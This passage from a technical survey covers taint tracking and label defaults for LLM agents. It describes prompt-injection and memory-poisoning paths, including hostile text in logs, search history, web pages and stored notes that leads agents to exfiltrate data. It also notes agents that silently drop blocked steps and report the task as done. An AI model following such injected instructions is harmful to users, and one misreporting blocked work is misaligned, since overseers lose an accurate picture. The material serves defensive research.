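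Kravchenko and colleagues tested APPA with three models on two sets of tasks. They designed one set, Bench-Corp, around APPA's features. It has 20 office scenarios, such as sending each employee only their own performance review. They ran the scenarios with a normal prompt and again with one that encouraged the model to follow instructions embedded in data.

| System on Bench-Corp | Tasks completed | Attacks that succeeded |
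|---|---|---|
| Permissive versions of APPA and FIDES | 90% to 92.5% | 30% to 39.5% |
| APPA | 88% to 90% | 0% |
| APPA without suggested remedies (one model) | 35% | 0% |
| APPA without separate branches (one model) | 56.5% | 0% |
| FIDES, in two configurations | 37% to 44.5% | 28% to 34.5% |

A remedy is a step that could clear a block, such as asking for approval of one exact call. A branch is a temporary copy of the agent that reads untrusted or private data and returns only a restricted answer, so the main context keeps its label. Without these features, APPA still stopped every attack, but it completed far fewer tasks.

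FIDES's results depend heavily on the policies Kravchenko and colleagues wrote for it, which didn't include Bench-Corp's rules on exact recipients or the order of steps. On the other set of tasks, which other researchers designed, again no attacks succeeded against APPA, and it completed 64% to 77% of them. With the DeepSeek model, both FIDES configurations completed more tasks than APPA, but both let some attacks through.

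None of these comparisons varied the share of tools with annotations. They show that an agent can work under APPA's checks, but not how often a missing cast would block it.

### Labels for whole tools: the SAMOS gateway

Ntousakis designed SAMOS, a gateway that enforces confidentiality rules on MCP tools. Each tool has a high or low label for the data it reads and another for the places it writes to. The tool's developer or the person who deploys the server must supply both labels. Optional annotations list the network addresses, files and programs that the tool needs.

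SAMOS also keeps a confidentiality level for the session and updates it after each call. Ntousakis applied SAMOS to the GitHub attack in which a public issue gets an agent to copy private data into a public repository. Reading the issue sets the session's level to low. When the agent then tries to read a private repository, whose level is high, SAMOS blocks it. This stops the attack one step earlier than a check on public posting would, but it also prevents a developer from having the agent consult private code while fixing a public bug. Ntousakis suggests using separate sessions for public and private data.

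The thesis contains no rule for a tool without annotations, and Ntousakis says its main limitation is that every tool must be annotated by hand. A session starts at low unless the user chooses high. If the gateway left the level unchanged after a call to an unannotated tool, the agent could read a private file through that tool while the session stayed at low, and then write the contents to a public repository. If the gateway treated the tool as high, it would block the tool whenever the agent had already read something public, even if the tool was only a calculator.

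Labelling whole tools is also too coarse for the GitHub server, whose file-reading tool handles both public and private repositories. Ntousakis proposes either changing the tool to return a label with each file, much as SEP-1913 would, or splitting it into two tools, in which case the model has to choose the right one. The only evidence for SAMOS is this case study, which includes no measurements of blocked attacks or completed tasks.

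### A label lost after an ordinary read

A correct label on a result doesn't help if the label disappears once the model reads the text. Liu (2026), in *From Tool Connection to Execution Control*, tested this with HCP, a system that stores sensitive content and gives the agent a reference to it, called a handle. The agent can send the content to another tool through a "pipe" without reading it, and the pipe checks whether the receiving tool accepts that kind of data.

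Liu tested HCP with a note containing personal data and a tool that the agent had permission to use but that didn't accept such data. HCP blocked the note when the agent sent it through the pipe. When the agent instead read the note normally and passed the same text to the same tool as an ordinary argument, HCP let the tool write it because the text no longer had its label. An access-control gateway that Liu built for comparison gave the same results.

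A stricter setting, "sealed reads", closed this route. The agent gets only a handle to a classified note, not its text, so it can't copy the text into an argument. But HCP then won't display the note even to a user who is entitled to see it. Sealed reads also can't stop the agent from sending the note's secret if it has already learned that secret elsewhere.

Liu then ran prescribed sequences of calls on real MCP servers. The table compares three kinds of control. Per-call permissions check whether the agent may use a tool on a particular target. A session budget restricts where the agent can send anything after it reads a secret.

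| Sequence | Per-call permissions | Session budget | Sealed reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy a secret to a file that the agent may write to but that must not contain secrets | **leaks** | blocked | blocked |
| Copy a secret to a permitted private file | works | **refused** | works |
| Read a secret, then send an unrelated note | works | **refused** | works |
| Send a secret the agent already knows | **leaks** | blocked | **leaks** |
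| Copy a secret that has no label | **leaks** | **leaks** | **leaks** |
| Copy a secret with the wrong label | **leaks** | **leaks** | **leaks** |

The bold entries are wrong. Liu chose the calls in advance, so the results show which calls each control permits but not how often a model would try them.

Sealed reads did best on labelled secrets, but every control failed when the label was missing. A fail-closed version would have to seal every unlabelled result. On a server without annotations, the agent would then receive only handles, and it couldn't summarize a page or answer a question about a file until someone labelled the data. This version would still leak the mislabelled secret.

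## Logs, search history and agent memory that come back without a label

One of Google's Gemini products read server logs, and another read a person's search history. Both records belonged to the customer but could contain text from strangers, and the security company Tenable found that attackers could use them to pass instructions to the model. Tenable's *The Trifecta* describes these two flaws and a third that leaked private data. SiliconANGLE's *‘Gemini Trifecta’ vulnerabilities in Google AI highlight risks of indirect prompt injection* (2025), a news report from 30 September, states that Google had fixed all three.

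### Two inputs that looked like the customer's own

Gemini Cloud Assist explains logs to customers who run services on Google's cloud. A log records details of every request a service receives, including some text that the sender chooses. Anyone who could reach a public service could therefore put an instruction in its log, even without an account. When a customer later asked Gemini to explain the entry, the summary could include the attacker's phishing link.

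The second product used a user's past searches to tailor its answers. A malicious website could add searches to the user's history, and Gemini could then treat them as instructions. The model could also access the user's location and facts it had saved about the user.

| Product | Path | Google's change |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud Assist | in: log entries | log summaries no longer contain clickable links |
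| Search personalization | in: search history | Google withdrew the vulnerable model and added layers of defence against prompt injection |
| Browsing tool | out: private data inside a web address that Gemini fetched | Google blocks this kind of leak when an injected instruction causes it |

These flaws involve inputs that a developer could easily leave off a list of untrusted sources. They aren't evidence that a taint tracker failed, because Tenable doesn't describe one in any of these products. Two of Google's three changes restrict output. For example, removing links from log summaries makes phishing harder, but a stranger's text can still reach the model and distort the summary.

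A taint tracker could mark every log entry as untrusted, or only the fields that the sender controls. Search history is harder to label because the planted searches came from the user's own browser and sat in the user's own account. A tracker that labels data by account would wrongly label them as trusted, and a fail-closed default can't correct that because it applies only to data without a label.

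### How a summary hides where a note came from

Logs and search histories keep the original wording of text from outside sources. Many agents instead use a language model to condense each session into short notes for later use, which can remove any sign that part of a note came from outside.

Xu, Xiao and colleagues named this problem in *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (2026). In their example, a web page tells the agent to resume a certain workflow whenever it sets up a monitor. The agent's memory note then describes this as the user's workflow. The instruction remains, but it now appears to come from the user, who has the authority to give it.

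*Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (Louck, 2026) gives a similar example that unfolds over several weeks. The table shows how an invented tracker would handle it. The tracker labels web pages and keeps one label for the whole context, but doesn't save labels with the agent's notes. The email tool requires a trusted context.

| Step | What happens | Fail-open | Fail-closed |
|---|---|---|---|
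| Read | The agent opens a page that says to send the customer list to a certain address whenever backups come up | untrusted | untrusted |
| Summary | The agent writes a note about backups in its own words | untrusted | untrusted |
| Storage | The memory system saves the note's text | no label | no label |
| Retrieval | Weeks later, the user asks about backups and the agent loads the note | **trusted** | untrusted |
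| Action | The agent tries to email the customer list | **sent** | blocked |

The note has the correct label when the agent writes it, but the memory system doesn't keep that label, so the note's effective label on retrieval is $d$. If the agent had tried to send the list in the first session, the tracker would have stopped it under either default, because the page was still in the context. The attack succeeds under the fail-open default only because the agent sends the list later.

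The same second-order flow occurs in web applications, but there the database returns the characters that the attacker sent, so a programmer can at least search for them. The agent's note may not contain any phrase from the page.

The fail-closed default also blocks actions based on notes that came from the user. If the user once asked the agent to send the weekly report to Ana, the note about that request has no label either, so the tracker blocks the report.

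Some trackers might instead label a note by its author. The agent wrote the note about backups, so a tracker that treats the agent's writing as trusted would wrongly label the note as trusted, and the email would go out under either default.

### How often poisoned notes persist and spread

Xu and colleagues measured how often language models misstate the source of text they summarize. They gave models a session containing a planted instruction, had them write a note about it, and then gave the note to an agent in a later task. They counted a note as laundered if it presented the outside text as the user's history, an established workflow or something the user had confirmed.

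One test used 96 attacks adapted from AgentDojo, a standard set of simulated office, banking, travel and chat tasks. A small Qwen model laundered 95 of the 96 notes, but only eight led to the action the attacker wanted. Counting only completed attacks can therefore make a memory look much safer than it is, because the other 87 laundered notes would still be in storage. On 30 attacks that the researchers wrote themselves, notes from a larger Qwen model led to the action the attacker wanted 28 times. The models were small and old by current standards, and they were prompted to write helpful notes but not to keep track of sources.

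*MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) used a newer model, GPT-5.6-Luna, and followed poisoned notes for longer. The benchmark has 155 task sequences and works with five memory systems. The main test used 93 of the sequences. It added one hostile instruction to a tool result during the first task, and the agent then continued with between two and 34 more tasks. *MemoryDojo* also tested instructions that another model had improved through repeated trials. Each cell below gives the result for the ordinary instruction, then for the improved one.

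| Memory system | Stored the instruction | Later tasks that retrieved it | Later tasks that carried it out | Sequences with at least one such task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM (linked notes) | 99% / 98% | 90% / 93% | 21% / 44% | 46% / 71% |
| Graphiti (graph of facts) | 98% / 100% | 33% / 31% | 8% / 9% | 25% / 30% |
| Letta (layered memory) | 99% / 96% | 65% / 72% | 15% / 46% | 17% / 51% |
| Mem0 (extracted facts) | 61% / 77% | 57% / 72% | 8% / 21% | 15% / 40% |
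| Memora (facts linked to episodes) | 98% / 99% | 86% / 93% | 20% / 30% | 39% / 67% |

Graphiti almost always stored the instruction but returned it in only a third of later tasks. In one banking run, it saved the hostile text word for word, but its search returned short facts that left the instruction out. The omission protected the user, although nobody had designed it as a defence.

The instruction also spread within memory. An agent that retrieves a poisoned note and acts on it may write a new note describing what it did. In 18% to 40% of cases where a later task retrieved the ordinary instruction, depending on the memory system, at least one retrieved entry was a copy made this way. For the improved instruction, the range was 37% to 63%. Deleting the original note would leave these copies behind, and a tracker that labelled only the original would miss them.

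The attack weakened when Yang and colleagues loaded about 50 harmless conversations before the first task and mixed tasks from different domains. The improved instruction then affected at most 5.3% of later tasks in any system, and none in Letta. But in Memora, 45% of the sequences still contained at least one affected task.

*MemSecBench* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) also tested whether an agent could remove the poison. It ran 310 cases in 24 combinations of agent software, memory system and model.

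| Outcome | Share |
|---|---|
| Hostile content persisted in memory | 84.2% of all cases |
| It persisted and later caused the intended harm | 50.3% of all cases |
| The agent removed or corrected it and kept every harmless memory the case required | 56.1% of poisoned cases |

In one example, a supplier's PDF gives payment details that are valid only until 30 June. The agent saves the details without the date and pays an obsolete account in July. An expiry date, like a label, is information about how far to rely on a note.

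Chen and colleagues wrote each later task to call for the poisoned memory, and in some cases the hostile content arrived as a direct instruction instead of in a file, so the 50.3% is not an estimate of what would happen in ordinary use. They also used a model to judge most of the outcomes, and its judgments matched those of two human annotators on about 91% of a sample of 500.

### Saving the label with the note

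To fix this, Xu and colleagues use a firewall called PPMF, which records each note's origin separately from its text. The platform fills in this record, so a note gains no authority if its text says that the user confirmed something. The trust levels, from lowest to highest, are unknown, external, trusted tool, user history, user-confirmed and system.

A note can combine claims from several sources, so PPMF applies the usual least-trusted rule to each claim separately. For example, if a note contains the user's preferred supplier and an account number from a web page, the supplier's name can count as user history while the account number stays external. The exception to the least-trusted rule is when the platform has recorded a user's approval for that particular target and kind of action.

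Before a tool call, PPMF finds the memories that support the call. It first looks for an explicit reference to a memory. If there is none, it compares details such as addresses, file names and account numbers with its records. If several memories match, it uses the lowest trust level among them. Reading requires a trust level of at least "external", and navigation requires "user history". Purchases, changes to credentials and other actions with outside effects need the user's confirmation.

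In Xu and colleagues' main tests, PPMF stopped every attack and allowed every legitimate action. This separation was built into the tests, because each legitimate action came with a recorded confirmation and no attack did. Their tests of partial defences are more informative. With notes from a small Qwen model, 26 of 30 attacks worked without a defence. A filter that looked for signs of origin after the summary stopped none of them, because the signs were already gone. When the model wrote the origin into the note's text but nothing enforced it, 29 attacks worked. Enforcement without reliable records stopped all the attacks but also blocked every confirmed action.

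NeuroTaint, the auditing tool from Cai and colleagues, also saves labels outside the text. In one of their scenarios, an agent stores a confidential revenue forecast, and three days later another session puts the figures in a report. NeuroTaint writes the forecast's label into a metadata field beside the stored text. It also saves its whole map of sources and tool calls at the end of the session and reloads it at the start of the next. Retrieving the forecast restores the label but raises no alarm, and NeuroTaint runs its check when the agent writes the report.

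This persistence largely explains NeuroTaint's lead over FIDES on flows between sessions or agents. Across the whole benchmark, NeuroTaint's precision of 92.1% corresponds to about 16 false alarms in 200 harmless scenarios. But NeuroTaint reads logs after the agent has acted, so it could alert a company that the customer list had been sent but couldn't stop the email.

### Authority that a summary cannot raise

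When an agent first writes a memory, Louck's system, TMA-NM, decides what the memory may be used for. The agent can't use memories from untrusted sources to justify a payment, a changed setting or a message that sends data out. The same restriction applies to any note based on those memories and to the output of a trusted tool that received them as input. The check doesn't use the memory's text, so rewording it doesn't remove the restriction.

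TMA-NM still has to let some outside information lead to action, or an agent could never pay an invoice that arrived by email. It allows the payment if two independent trusted sources, such as a supplier register and the bank, confirm the account number. Two copies of the same web page don't count. The user can also authorise that exact payment once.

Louck also ran one of the few experiments that change only the default. It tested lineage defences, which record what each memory came from and allow an action if the record leads to a trusted source. When the record is inconclusive, the defence has to allow or deny the action by default. Louck tried both defaults with three models.

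| Rule | Attacks through the agent's summary | Attacks through a trusted tool that repeats hostile text | Legitimate actions, clear origin | Legitimate actions, unclear origin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lineage, allow if unclear | 78% succeed | 74% succeed | 100% allowed | 100% allowed |
| Lineage, deny if unclear | 0% | 74% succeed | 100% allowed | **0% allowed** |
| TMA-NM | 0% | 0% | 100% allowed | 100% allowed |

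The stricter default stopped attacks through summaries but blocked every legitimate action whose origin was unclear. It did not stop attacks through the trusted tool, because the recorded origin there was clear but wrong. TMA-NM did well in every column because its monitor had recorded the origin of each memory at the start, so no origin was unclear. If a memory reached the store without passing the monitor, TMA-NM would need a default too.

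Louck also found that attacks through laundered memories succeeded 68% of the time against a tracker modelled on FIDES and a similar system, CaMeL. Louck had configured this tracker to treat memory as safe, which is a fail-open default for everything in storage. Jiang, Bai and colleagues (2026) point out in *PerMIT* that the result applies to that configuration and not to every use of FIDES or CaMeL.

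Louck supported the design with three theorems about a small model of an agent's memory, which has three slots, at most two sessions and a requirement for two confirming sources. A program called TLC checked every state the model can reach:

- If a defence decides from a memory's text, or from a lineage record that rewording can alter, an attack exists. TLC found one that takes three steps: write, paraphrase, act.
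- If the system doesn't record origins when it writes memories, an attack exists.
- If it records them and applies TMA-NM's rules, no attack exists in any of the 3,270 reachable states.

Louck extended the third result towards stores of any size. The TLC model checker confirmed that no single step in the small model can break the safety condition, but Louck argued by hand that this also holds for larger stores.

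All three results assume that the monitor has the correct origin for every write. It gets the origin from the channel, such as the user's prompt or an authenticated tool, and treats unrecognised channels as untrusted. This default covers a source that nobody listed, but not Gemini's search history if the developers register it as a channel for the user's own words. The theorems would still be true, but they wouldn't apply, because the monitor could have the wrong origin for a write.

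### Keeping untrusted notes out of the model's sight

TMA-NM lets the model read untrusted memories, so a poisoned note can still bias an answer. Jiang and colleagues' system, PerMIT, hides untrusted notes until someone approves them. It trusts only what the user types and the exact values that the user or a model acting as the user's verifier confirms. It treats all tool output, and any summary of it, as untrusted.

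Jiang and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that searches the web for a dentist. One result contains a hidden instruction to forward the user's files. PerMIT stores the results as untrusted and gives the main model only a reference to them. In the next session, the user asks the agent to email the dentist's number to the user's sister. A separate reader with no tools searches the stored text, and the main model writes an email containing a reference to whatever the reader found. Before the email goes out, PerMIT shows the user the exact text that the reference stands for, so the user can reject it if it is the hidden instruction. If it is the phone number and the user accepts it, PerMIT saves a new copy that the email tool may use again, while the original stays untrusted.

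Jiang and colleagues proved two theorems about this design and checked them in the proof assistant Lean. Under the first, sensitive tools receive only values that the user typed or that someone confirmed for that tool. The second covers two runs with the same typed input, random choices and schedule but different untrusted memories. If PerMIT shows the same things for approval and gets the same decisions in both runs, the agent behaves identically, so hidden text can influence the agent only through what the approval screen shows.

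These proofs cover runs of any length, unlike Louck's exhaustive check. They assume that PerMIT labels data by its true source, never alters a stored entry and displays the value it will use. The first theorem also assumes that an acceptance means the user intends that value for that tool, which may be false if the user is hurried or the verifier is mistaken. An acceptance also isn't tied to a purpose, so a number confirmed for one email can appear in another without being confirmed again.

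The researchers tested PerMIT on Trojan Hippo, a set of attacks that lie dormant in memory until a later session. With a language model checking each approval, no attack succeeded. Even when PerMIT approved everything, only 0% to 10% of attacks succeeded, depending on the main model. Most of the protection in these tests therefore came from hiding the notes, so the tests are weaker evidence of how well the approvals work.

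### SPA's labels across queries

*SPA* also separates planning from stored text. Its planner writes a complete plan for each request before any tool runs, and SPA checks the labels at every step. SPA saves each result with its label. In later requests, the planner receives a description of the result that an earlier planner wrote before the tools ran, so the description can't contain anything from a hostile page.

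Suppose that on Monday the agent fetches an invoice in which an attacker has changed the account number, and on Tuesday the user asks the agent to pay it. The attack needs no hidden instruction, because the changed account number is enough to misdirect the payment. SPA restores the invoice's untrusted label when the plan retrieves it. If the payment tool requires trusted input, SPA rejects the plan. It would also reject a genuine invoice, because both would have the same label.

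The SPA paper splits 97 AgentDojo tasks into sequences of two to five requests, so that later requests depend on saved results. When a needed result was in storage, the agent's plan retrieved it 89.9% of the time with label checks and 95.4% without. The checks did little to stop the agent from finding its earlier work but often stopped it from using it, and the share of tasks completed fell from 62.5% to 35.3%.

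The attack results are much less informative. Attacks succeeded in 0.3% of runs without label checks and 0.2% with them. Even when the planner could read the stored text, the rate was only 0.6%. The researchers acknowledge that their attack was a weak test of delayed poisoning. Most of the planted instructions targeted the agent's current task, and few became part of a later plan.

### Memories from before labelling began

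An agent that has been in use for a year may have thousands of notes with no record of origin. The repairs handle these notes in different ways, but none would let the agent simply trust them if the developer followed the published rules.

| System | What would happen to an old note |
|---|---|
| NeuroTaint | It has no label to restore, but the default policy lists memory retrieval as a source, so the tool can still report the note if it influences a sink |
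| PPMF | It counts as unknown, below text from the web, and can't support any tool call until the user confirms the action |
| TMA-NM | It has to enter the store as a new write, and counts as untrusted unless the monitor can establish its origin |
| PerMIT | The main model sees only a reference, unless the note has a valid record of approval |
| SPA | Any plan that retrieves it fails |

SPA has the strictest rule. It rejects the whole plan if a stored result has no label, even though a note labelled untrusted could still go to a tool with low requirements. Missing labels shouldn't occur in normal use, because SPA starts with an empty store and saves only labelled results. A developer who imported old notes would have to label them first.

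Xu and colleagues tested the effect of missing origin records in 726 scenarios based on AgentDojo. When they removed 20% of the records, no attack got through and 81.4% of the confirmed legitimate actions still worked, so the share of actions blocked was close to the share of records missing. In a store written entirely before labelling began, every origin record would be missing, and the user would have to confirm each action that relied on an old note.

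The same researchers' tests of false records suggest that developers should not avoid these questions by importing everything as user history. Attacks succeeded 8.8% of the time when the researchers forged 10% of the confirmations, and 11.2% of the time when they understated the risk of 10% of actions. GitHub's plan for its cache memory carries the same risk because it imports old files into the most trusted branch.

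Asking the user about each note works for simple facts, since most people can tell whether they want the weekly report to go to Ana. A note that reads "pays this supplier through the new account" is harder to judge, because a note that came from untrusted content looks like the user's own habit, and the user may not remember whether it is. The approval screen should at least show that the note's origin is unknown.

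The user also cannot rely on the agent to clean up its own memory. In MemSecBench, such repairs often failed, and the failure rate varied greatly between memory systems. Deleting the whole store would remove every copy of a hostile instruction, but the agent would then have to relearn the user's preferences.

If the organisation has kept full transcripts, it can reconstruct many of the labels. It would start with the oldest session and give each note the lowest label of anything the agent had read by then, including earlier notes. A note could count as trusted if its session contained only the user's words. If the agent opened a web page during the session, the note would be untrusted, and so would later notes from sessions that retrieved it. Working from oldest to newest matters because, as Yang and colleagues found, a hostile instruction often returns through a copy, and the agent may have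 written that copy in a session where it never opened the original page. Notes without a transcript would have to stay untrusted.

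## What treating unlabelled data as untrusted costs in work done and approvals asked

Leaving an old note untrusted is safe, but the user then has to approve each action that relies on it. A fail-closed default treats all unlabelled data this way, and the number of approvals grows with the length of the task.

### One missing label in a ten-step task

In this invented example, an office agent prepares for a new employee, Noor. The agent keeps one label for its whole context, and each sink requires a trusted context or the user's approval. The list of meeting rooms is harmless, but nobody has labelled the tool that reads it.

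| Step | Action | Fail-open | Fail-closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Create a folder for Noor's documents | runs | runs |
| 2 | Read the list of meeting rooms (no label) | context stays trusted | context becomes untrusted |
| 3 | Book a room for the first meeting | runs | **asks** |
| 4 | Put the meeting in the team calendar | runs | **asks** |
| 5 | Read the staff directory (trusted) | no change | no change |
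| 6 | Email Noor the staff handbook | runs | **asks** |
| 7 | Order a laptop | runs | **asks** |
| 8 | Request a door pass | runs | **asks** |
| 9 | Add Noor to the team's mailing list | runs | **asks** |
| 10 | Announce Noor's arrival in the staff chat | runs | **asks** |
| | Approvals | 0 | 7 |

Without a tracker, an agent that asked before every sink would need eight approvals, so the missing label removes almost all the benefit of tracking. Only steps 3 and 4 use the room list. The other five requests come from label creep, the spread of a restrictive label to actions that have nothing to do with the data it came from. *Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models* (Siddiqui, Gaonkar and colleagues, 2024) points out that label creep sets in quickly when a model draws on documents from many sources.

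Timing matters too. If the agent had read the room list at step 9, it would have needed only one approval. The default also costs less when the context is going to become untrusted anyway. If step 5 were a supplier's web page with an untrusted label, the fail-open tracker would ask five times and the fail-closed tracker seven. Let $S(k)$ be the number of sinks after step $k$, $m$ the step that brings in the first unlabelled result, and $u$ the step that brings in the first result labelled untrusted. The stricter default then adds

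$$S(\min(m,u)) - S(u)$$

approvals, which here is $7 - 5 = 2$. If the task has no result labelled untrusted, $S(u)$ is zero and the default accounts for all seven.

### How many tasks agents finish under label checks

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on the 97 AgentDojo tasks with GPT-4o, an older model. They first ran the tasks without attacks, then added instructions written by an attacker who knew the agent's tools. Nobody could approve a blocked call, so the agent had to find another way to do the task or fail. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed without attacks, and the number of attacks that succeeded after the researchers removed cases the benchmark had scored incorrectly.

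| Agent | Office | Travel | Banking | Chat | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no label checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% | 152 |
| Ordinary, label checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% | 0 |
| FIDES, no label checks | 63.5% | 50.0% | 65.0% | 63.8% | 21 |
| FIDES, label checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% | 0 |

Label checks stopped every attack, but they halved the number of office tasks the ordinary agent completed and cut its completed chat tasks by even more. The agent lost no travel tasks, because many travel tools could run in an untrusted context as long as no private data leaked. How many tasks the agent loses therefore depends on what the sinks require as well as on the labels.

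Some tasks failed because the policy worked as intended. Many banking tasks tell the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the policy is meant to prevent. Other tasks failed because the model sometimes confused the names of hidden results. With OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%.

Wang and colleagues report that CaMeL, a similar design in which the plan can't depend on what the tools return, achieved provable security on 77% of the tasks in its evaluation. That figure isn't directly comparable with those in the table because the two teams ran separate evaluations. In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) estimate that designs such as FIDES and CaMeL reduce task completion on AgentDojo by up to 30%.

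No labels were missing in the FIDES experiment, so it doesn't measure how a default for missing labels affects the work an agent completes or the approvals it asks for. Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it. They therefore knew in advance where every attack would come from, which a developer with a new set of tools doesn't know.

The results do suggest a minimum number of calls that a fail-closed system with the same tools and policies would block. If an untrusted field loses its label, the default restores the correct value and nothing changes. If a trusted field loses its label, the default marks it as untrusted, which may cause the tracker to block another call. Missing labels can therefore increase the number of blocked calls but not reduce it, provided the model behaves the same way. To measure the increase, researchers would have to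 remove labels at random and repeat the tasks under both defaults. Xu and colleagues' test with missing origin records came close to this, but only for agent memory.

### How many tasks agents finish without help

Many agents that don't track labels already ask for approval. Copilot Chat in Visual Studio Code, for example, runs read-only tools without asking but asks before using others. Kolluri and colleagues argue that earlier studies made label checks look worse than they are. Those studies counted a task as complete for an agent with label checks only if it needed no approvals, but credited an agent without label checks for tasks in which a real user would have had to approve several calls.

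Their alternative is to count approvals. Let $v(\tau)$ be the number of calls in a run $\tau$ that need one. For $n$ tasks, the completion rate with at most $k$ approvals per task is

$$\text{TCR@}k = \frac{1}{n}\,\bigl|\{\,i : \tau_i \text{ completes task } i \text{ and } v(\tau_i) \le k\,\}\bigr|.$$

TCR@0 is the share of tasks the agent finishes alone, and TCR@∞ is the share it finishes with unlimited approvals.

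The researchers used this measure to test Prudentia, a planner built on FIDES. FIDES doesn't show the model the label policy, so the model may break it by accident. Prudentia shows the model what each tool requires and has it write a plan before it opens hidden text. The model can then open the text and accept an untrusted context, or ask the user to endorse the text first.

Endorsement can reduce the number of approvals. If a harmless but untrusted email contains a to-do list of ten items that each need a protected tool, the user can endorse the email once instead of approving ten calls. The agent doesn't need to ask when no protected call will follow. In one test, Prudentia summarized a day's appointments and found a password-reset link in an email without asking for anything, since it only had to show the user the result.

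These are the AgentDojo results with GPT-5, averaged over five runs:

| Agent | Completed with no approvals | With at most one | With any number | Total approvals in completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks before every consequential call | 35.1% | 63.2% | 72.3% | 52.0 |
| Ordinary agent with label checks | 43.4% | 66.2% | 72.3% | 40.4 |
| FIDES | 57.1% | 72.7% | 78.9% | 41.3 |
| Prudentia | 72.7% | 79.5% | 80.0% | 7.3 |

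Label checks alone avoided about a fifth of the approvals. Prudentia avoided most of the rest and finished more tasks without help than the ordinary agent did with unlimited help. But it needs a capable model. With GPT-4o, it finished 42.5% of the tasks without help, compared with 50.3% for FIDES, and cost about twice as much to run. The researchers hadn't yet tried to reduce that cost.

They also ran 84 browser tests from the WASP benchmark, which is unrelated to the SQL tool. The user wanted the agent to upvote or comment on a post, and the page contained a hostile instruction. The instruction diverted the ordinary agent in 15% to 61% of cases, depending on the model and website. Prudentia resisted every attack and needed no approvals, because it could upvote or comment without reading the hostile text. Tasks that depend on the text's content are harder.

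No real users took part in these experiments. Kolluri and colleagues assumed that a person would approve every call in a successful run and stop every attack. They also supplied all the labels, so the approval counts leave out requests that missing labels would cause.

### Approvals that nobody reads

People pay less attention to the hundredth approval request than to the first. Wang and colleagues reviewed 59 papers, 21 agent products and 26 security plug-ins, and found that 15 of the 21 products asked for approval while the agent worked. A single task given to Claude Code, such as reorganizing the code that handles logins, can trigger dozens of approval prompts. Wang and colleagues warn that users become "OK-button machines", a problem known as approval fatigue.

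How often people approve an agent's actions without reading the request is much less certain. Wang and colleagues state that people click through more than 90% of browser security warnings unread, but the study they cite is about how security analysts regard false alarms, so it doesn't establish a rate for browser users or for people supervising agents. A better study would plant a few harmful requests among ordinary ones and count how many of the harmful ones people approved.

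The rate matters because a fail-closed default protects users only when they answer its prompts correctly. Suppose a stranger has edited the room list in the ten-step task, and the resulting harmful call is equally likely to come at any of the seven prompts. A user who reads the first two prompts and approves the rest without looking has a two in seven chance, or 29%, of catching it. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* treats such lapses, like mistakes by administrators and developers, as something the design has to allow for.

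Many products reduce prompts with an "always allow" button. Each click widens what the agent may do, and the review found only two products in which users could narrow the permissions again. Another method is to let commands run freely inside a sandbox and ask the user only when a command needs access outside it. Anthropic reports that this cut Claude Code's prompts by 84%, according to Wang and colleagues. Sandboxing works well for editing and testing code, but it can't remove the prompt for sending an email, because the email has to leave the sandbox.

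Including the reason in the prompt can help too, since some products ask whether to allow an action without giving any context. If the prompt at step 3 included the unlabelled room list as the reason, a developer could label the tool that supplies it and remove all seven requests.

### Refusals that nobody notices

When the tracker asks for approval, the user at least learns that it has intervened. Many systems instead report a block only to the model. FIDES puts the notice in the tool's result so that the model can try another approach. This helps when another approach exists, but it also allows the silent over-blocking that Wang and colleagues warn about. In the ten-step task, an agent that couldn't request the door pass might leave it out and report that everything was ready for Noor.

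The review gives CaMeL as an example, but it infers the danger from how such systems work and doesn't measure how often it occurs. Kolluri and colleagues observed a more obvious failure, in which the agent kept repeating a call that the policy didn't allow. A user would soon stop this if they were watching the screen, but not if they had left the agent running overnight.

The problem can also go unnoticed in completion rates. One AgentDojo task asks the agent to change the user's password if it finds a suspicious transaction. In one of Costa and colleagues' runs, FIDES had hidden a large payment's description, which came from an untrusted source. The model saw only trusted details such as the amount and date, judged the payment suspicious and changed the password. The benchmark counted this as a success.

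Developers can look for silent blocks in a tracker's log, and a dry run records them without interrupting anyone. To find out whether the blocks made the agent's work worse, they also need to compare its answers with and without them.

### Lowering the number of approvals

The number of approvals in Noor's case depends heavily on how the tracker works. All the designs below use a fail-closed default, and the table assumes each one works perfectly.

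| Design | Approvals |
|---|---|
| One label for the whole context | 7 |
| Labels only from inputs that influenced the call | 2 (steps 3 and 4) |
| The user endorses the room list at step 2 | 1 |
| The planning model never sees the room list | 0, if the booking and calendar tools accept an untrusted room name |
| A developer labels the room list as trusted | 0 |

The last row has the best outcome, but it requires someone to know that the list is safe. APPA's casts can supply the same missing label at the sink. Endorsement leaves the decision to the user, and a single mistaken click would unblock all seven calls.

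**Permissive propagation.** Siddiqui and colleagues designed a way to drop the labels of inputs that the model didn't need. The model first answers a prompt $x$ using its full context $C$, which gives an output $y$. The system then takes $C_{|L'}$, the part of the context that a less restrictive label $L'$ allows, and checks how well the model would have predicted the same output from that part alone. It accepts the smaller context if

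$$U(p(y \mid x, C)) - U(p(y \mid x, C_{|L'})) \le \lambda,$$

where $U$ measures how well the model predicts the output and $\lambda$ is the loss the developer will tolerate. Finally, the model writes a new answer from the smaller context, and the system returns only that answer.

In one of their examples, the question is the population of New York City. A trusted source gives 8.4 million and an untrusted one gives 8 million. The model can answer from the trusted source alone, so its answer doesn't need an untrusted label.

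Rewriting the answer makes the method safe. If the system wrongly decides that an untrusted document had no influence, the rewritten answer may be worse, but it can't contain anything from that document, because the model no longer has it. This guarantee covers only documents with correct labels. Siddiqui and colleagues recommend giving unlabelled documents the most restrictive label, which keeps the method fail-closed.

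The tests used small and large versions of Llama 2, now a very old model. In 20 short agent conversations where a better label was possible, the system found it 17 times with the small model and 19 times with the large one. On longer news articles, it found the better label in only 57% of such cases with the small model and 39% with the large one.

The method needs extra model calls. Their number can grow very quickly when there are many labels, but it stays small with only "trusted" and "untrusted". An attacker can also add distracting text that keeps the system from finding a better label, which leaves the user with the restrictions the method was meant to remove.

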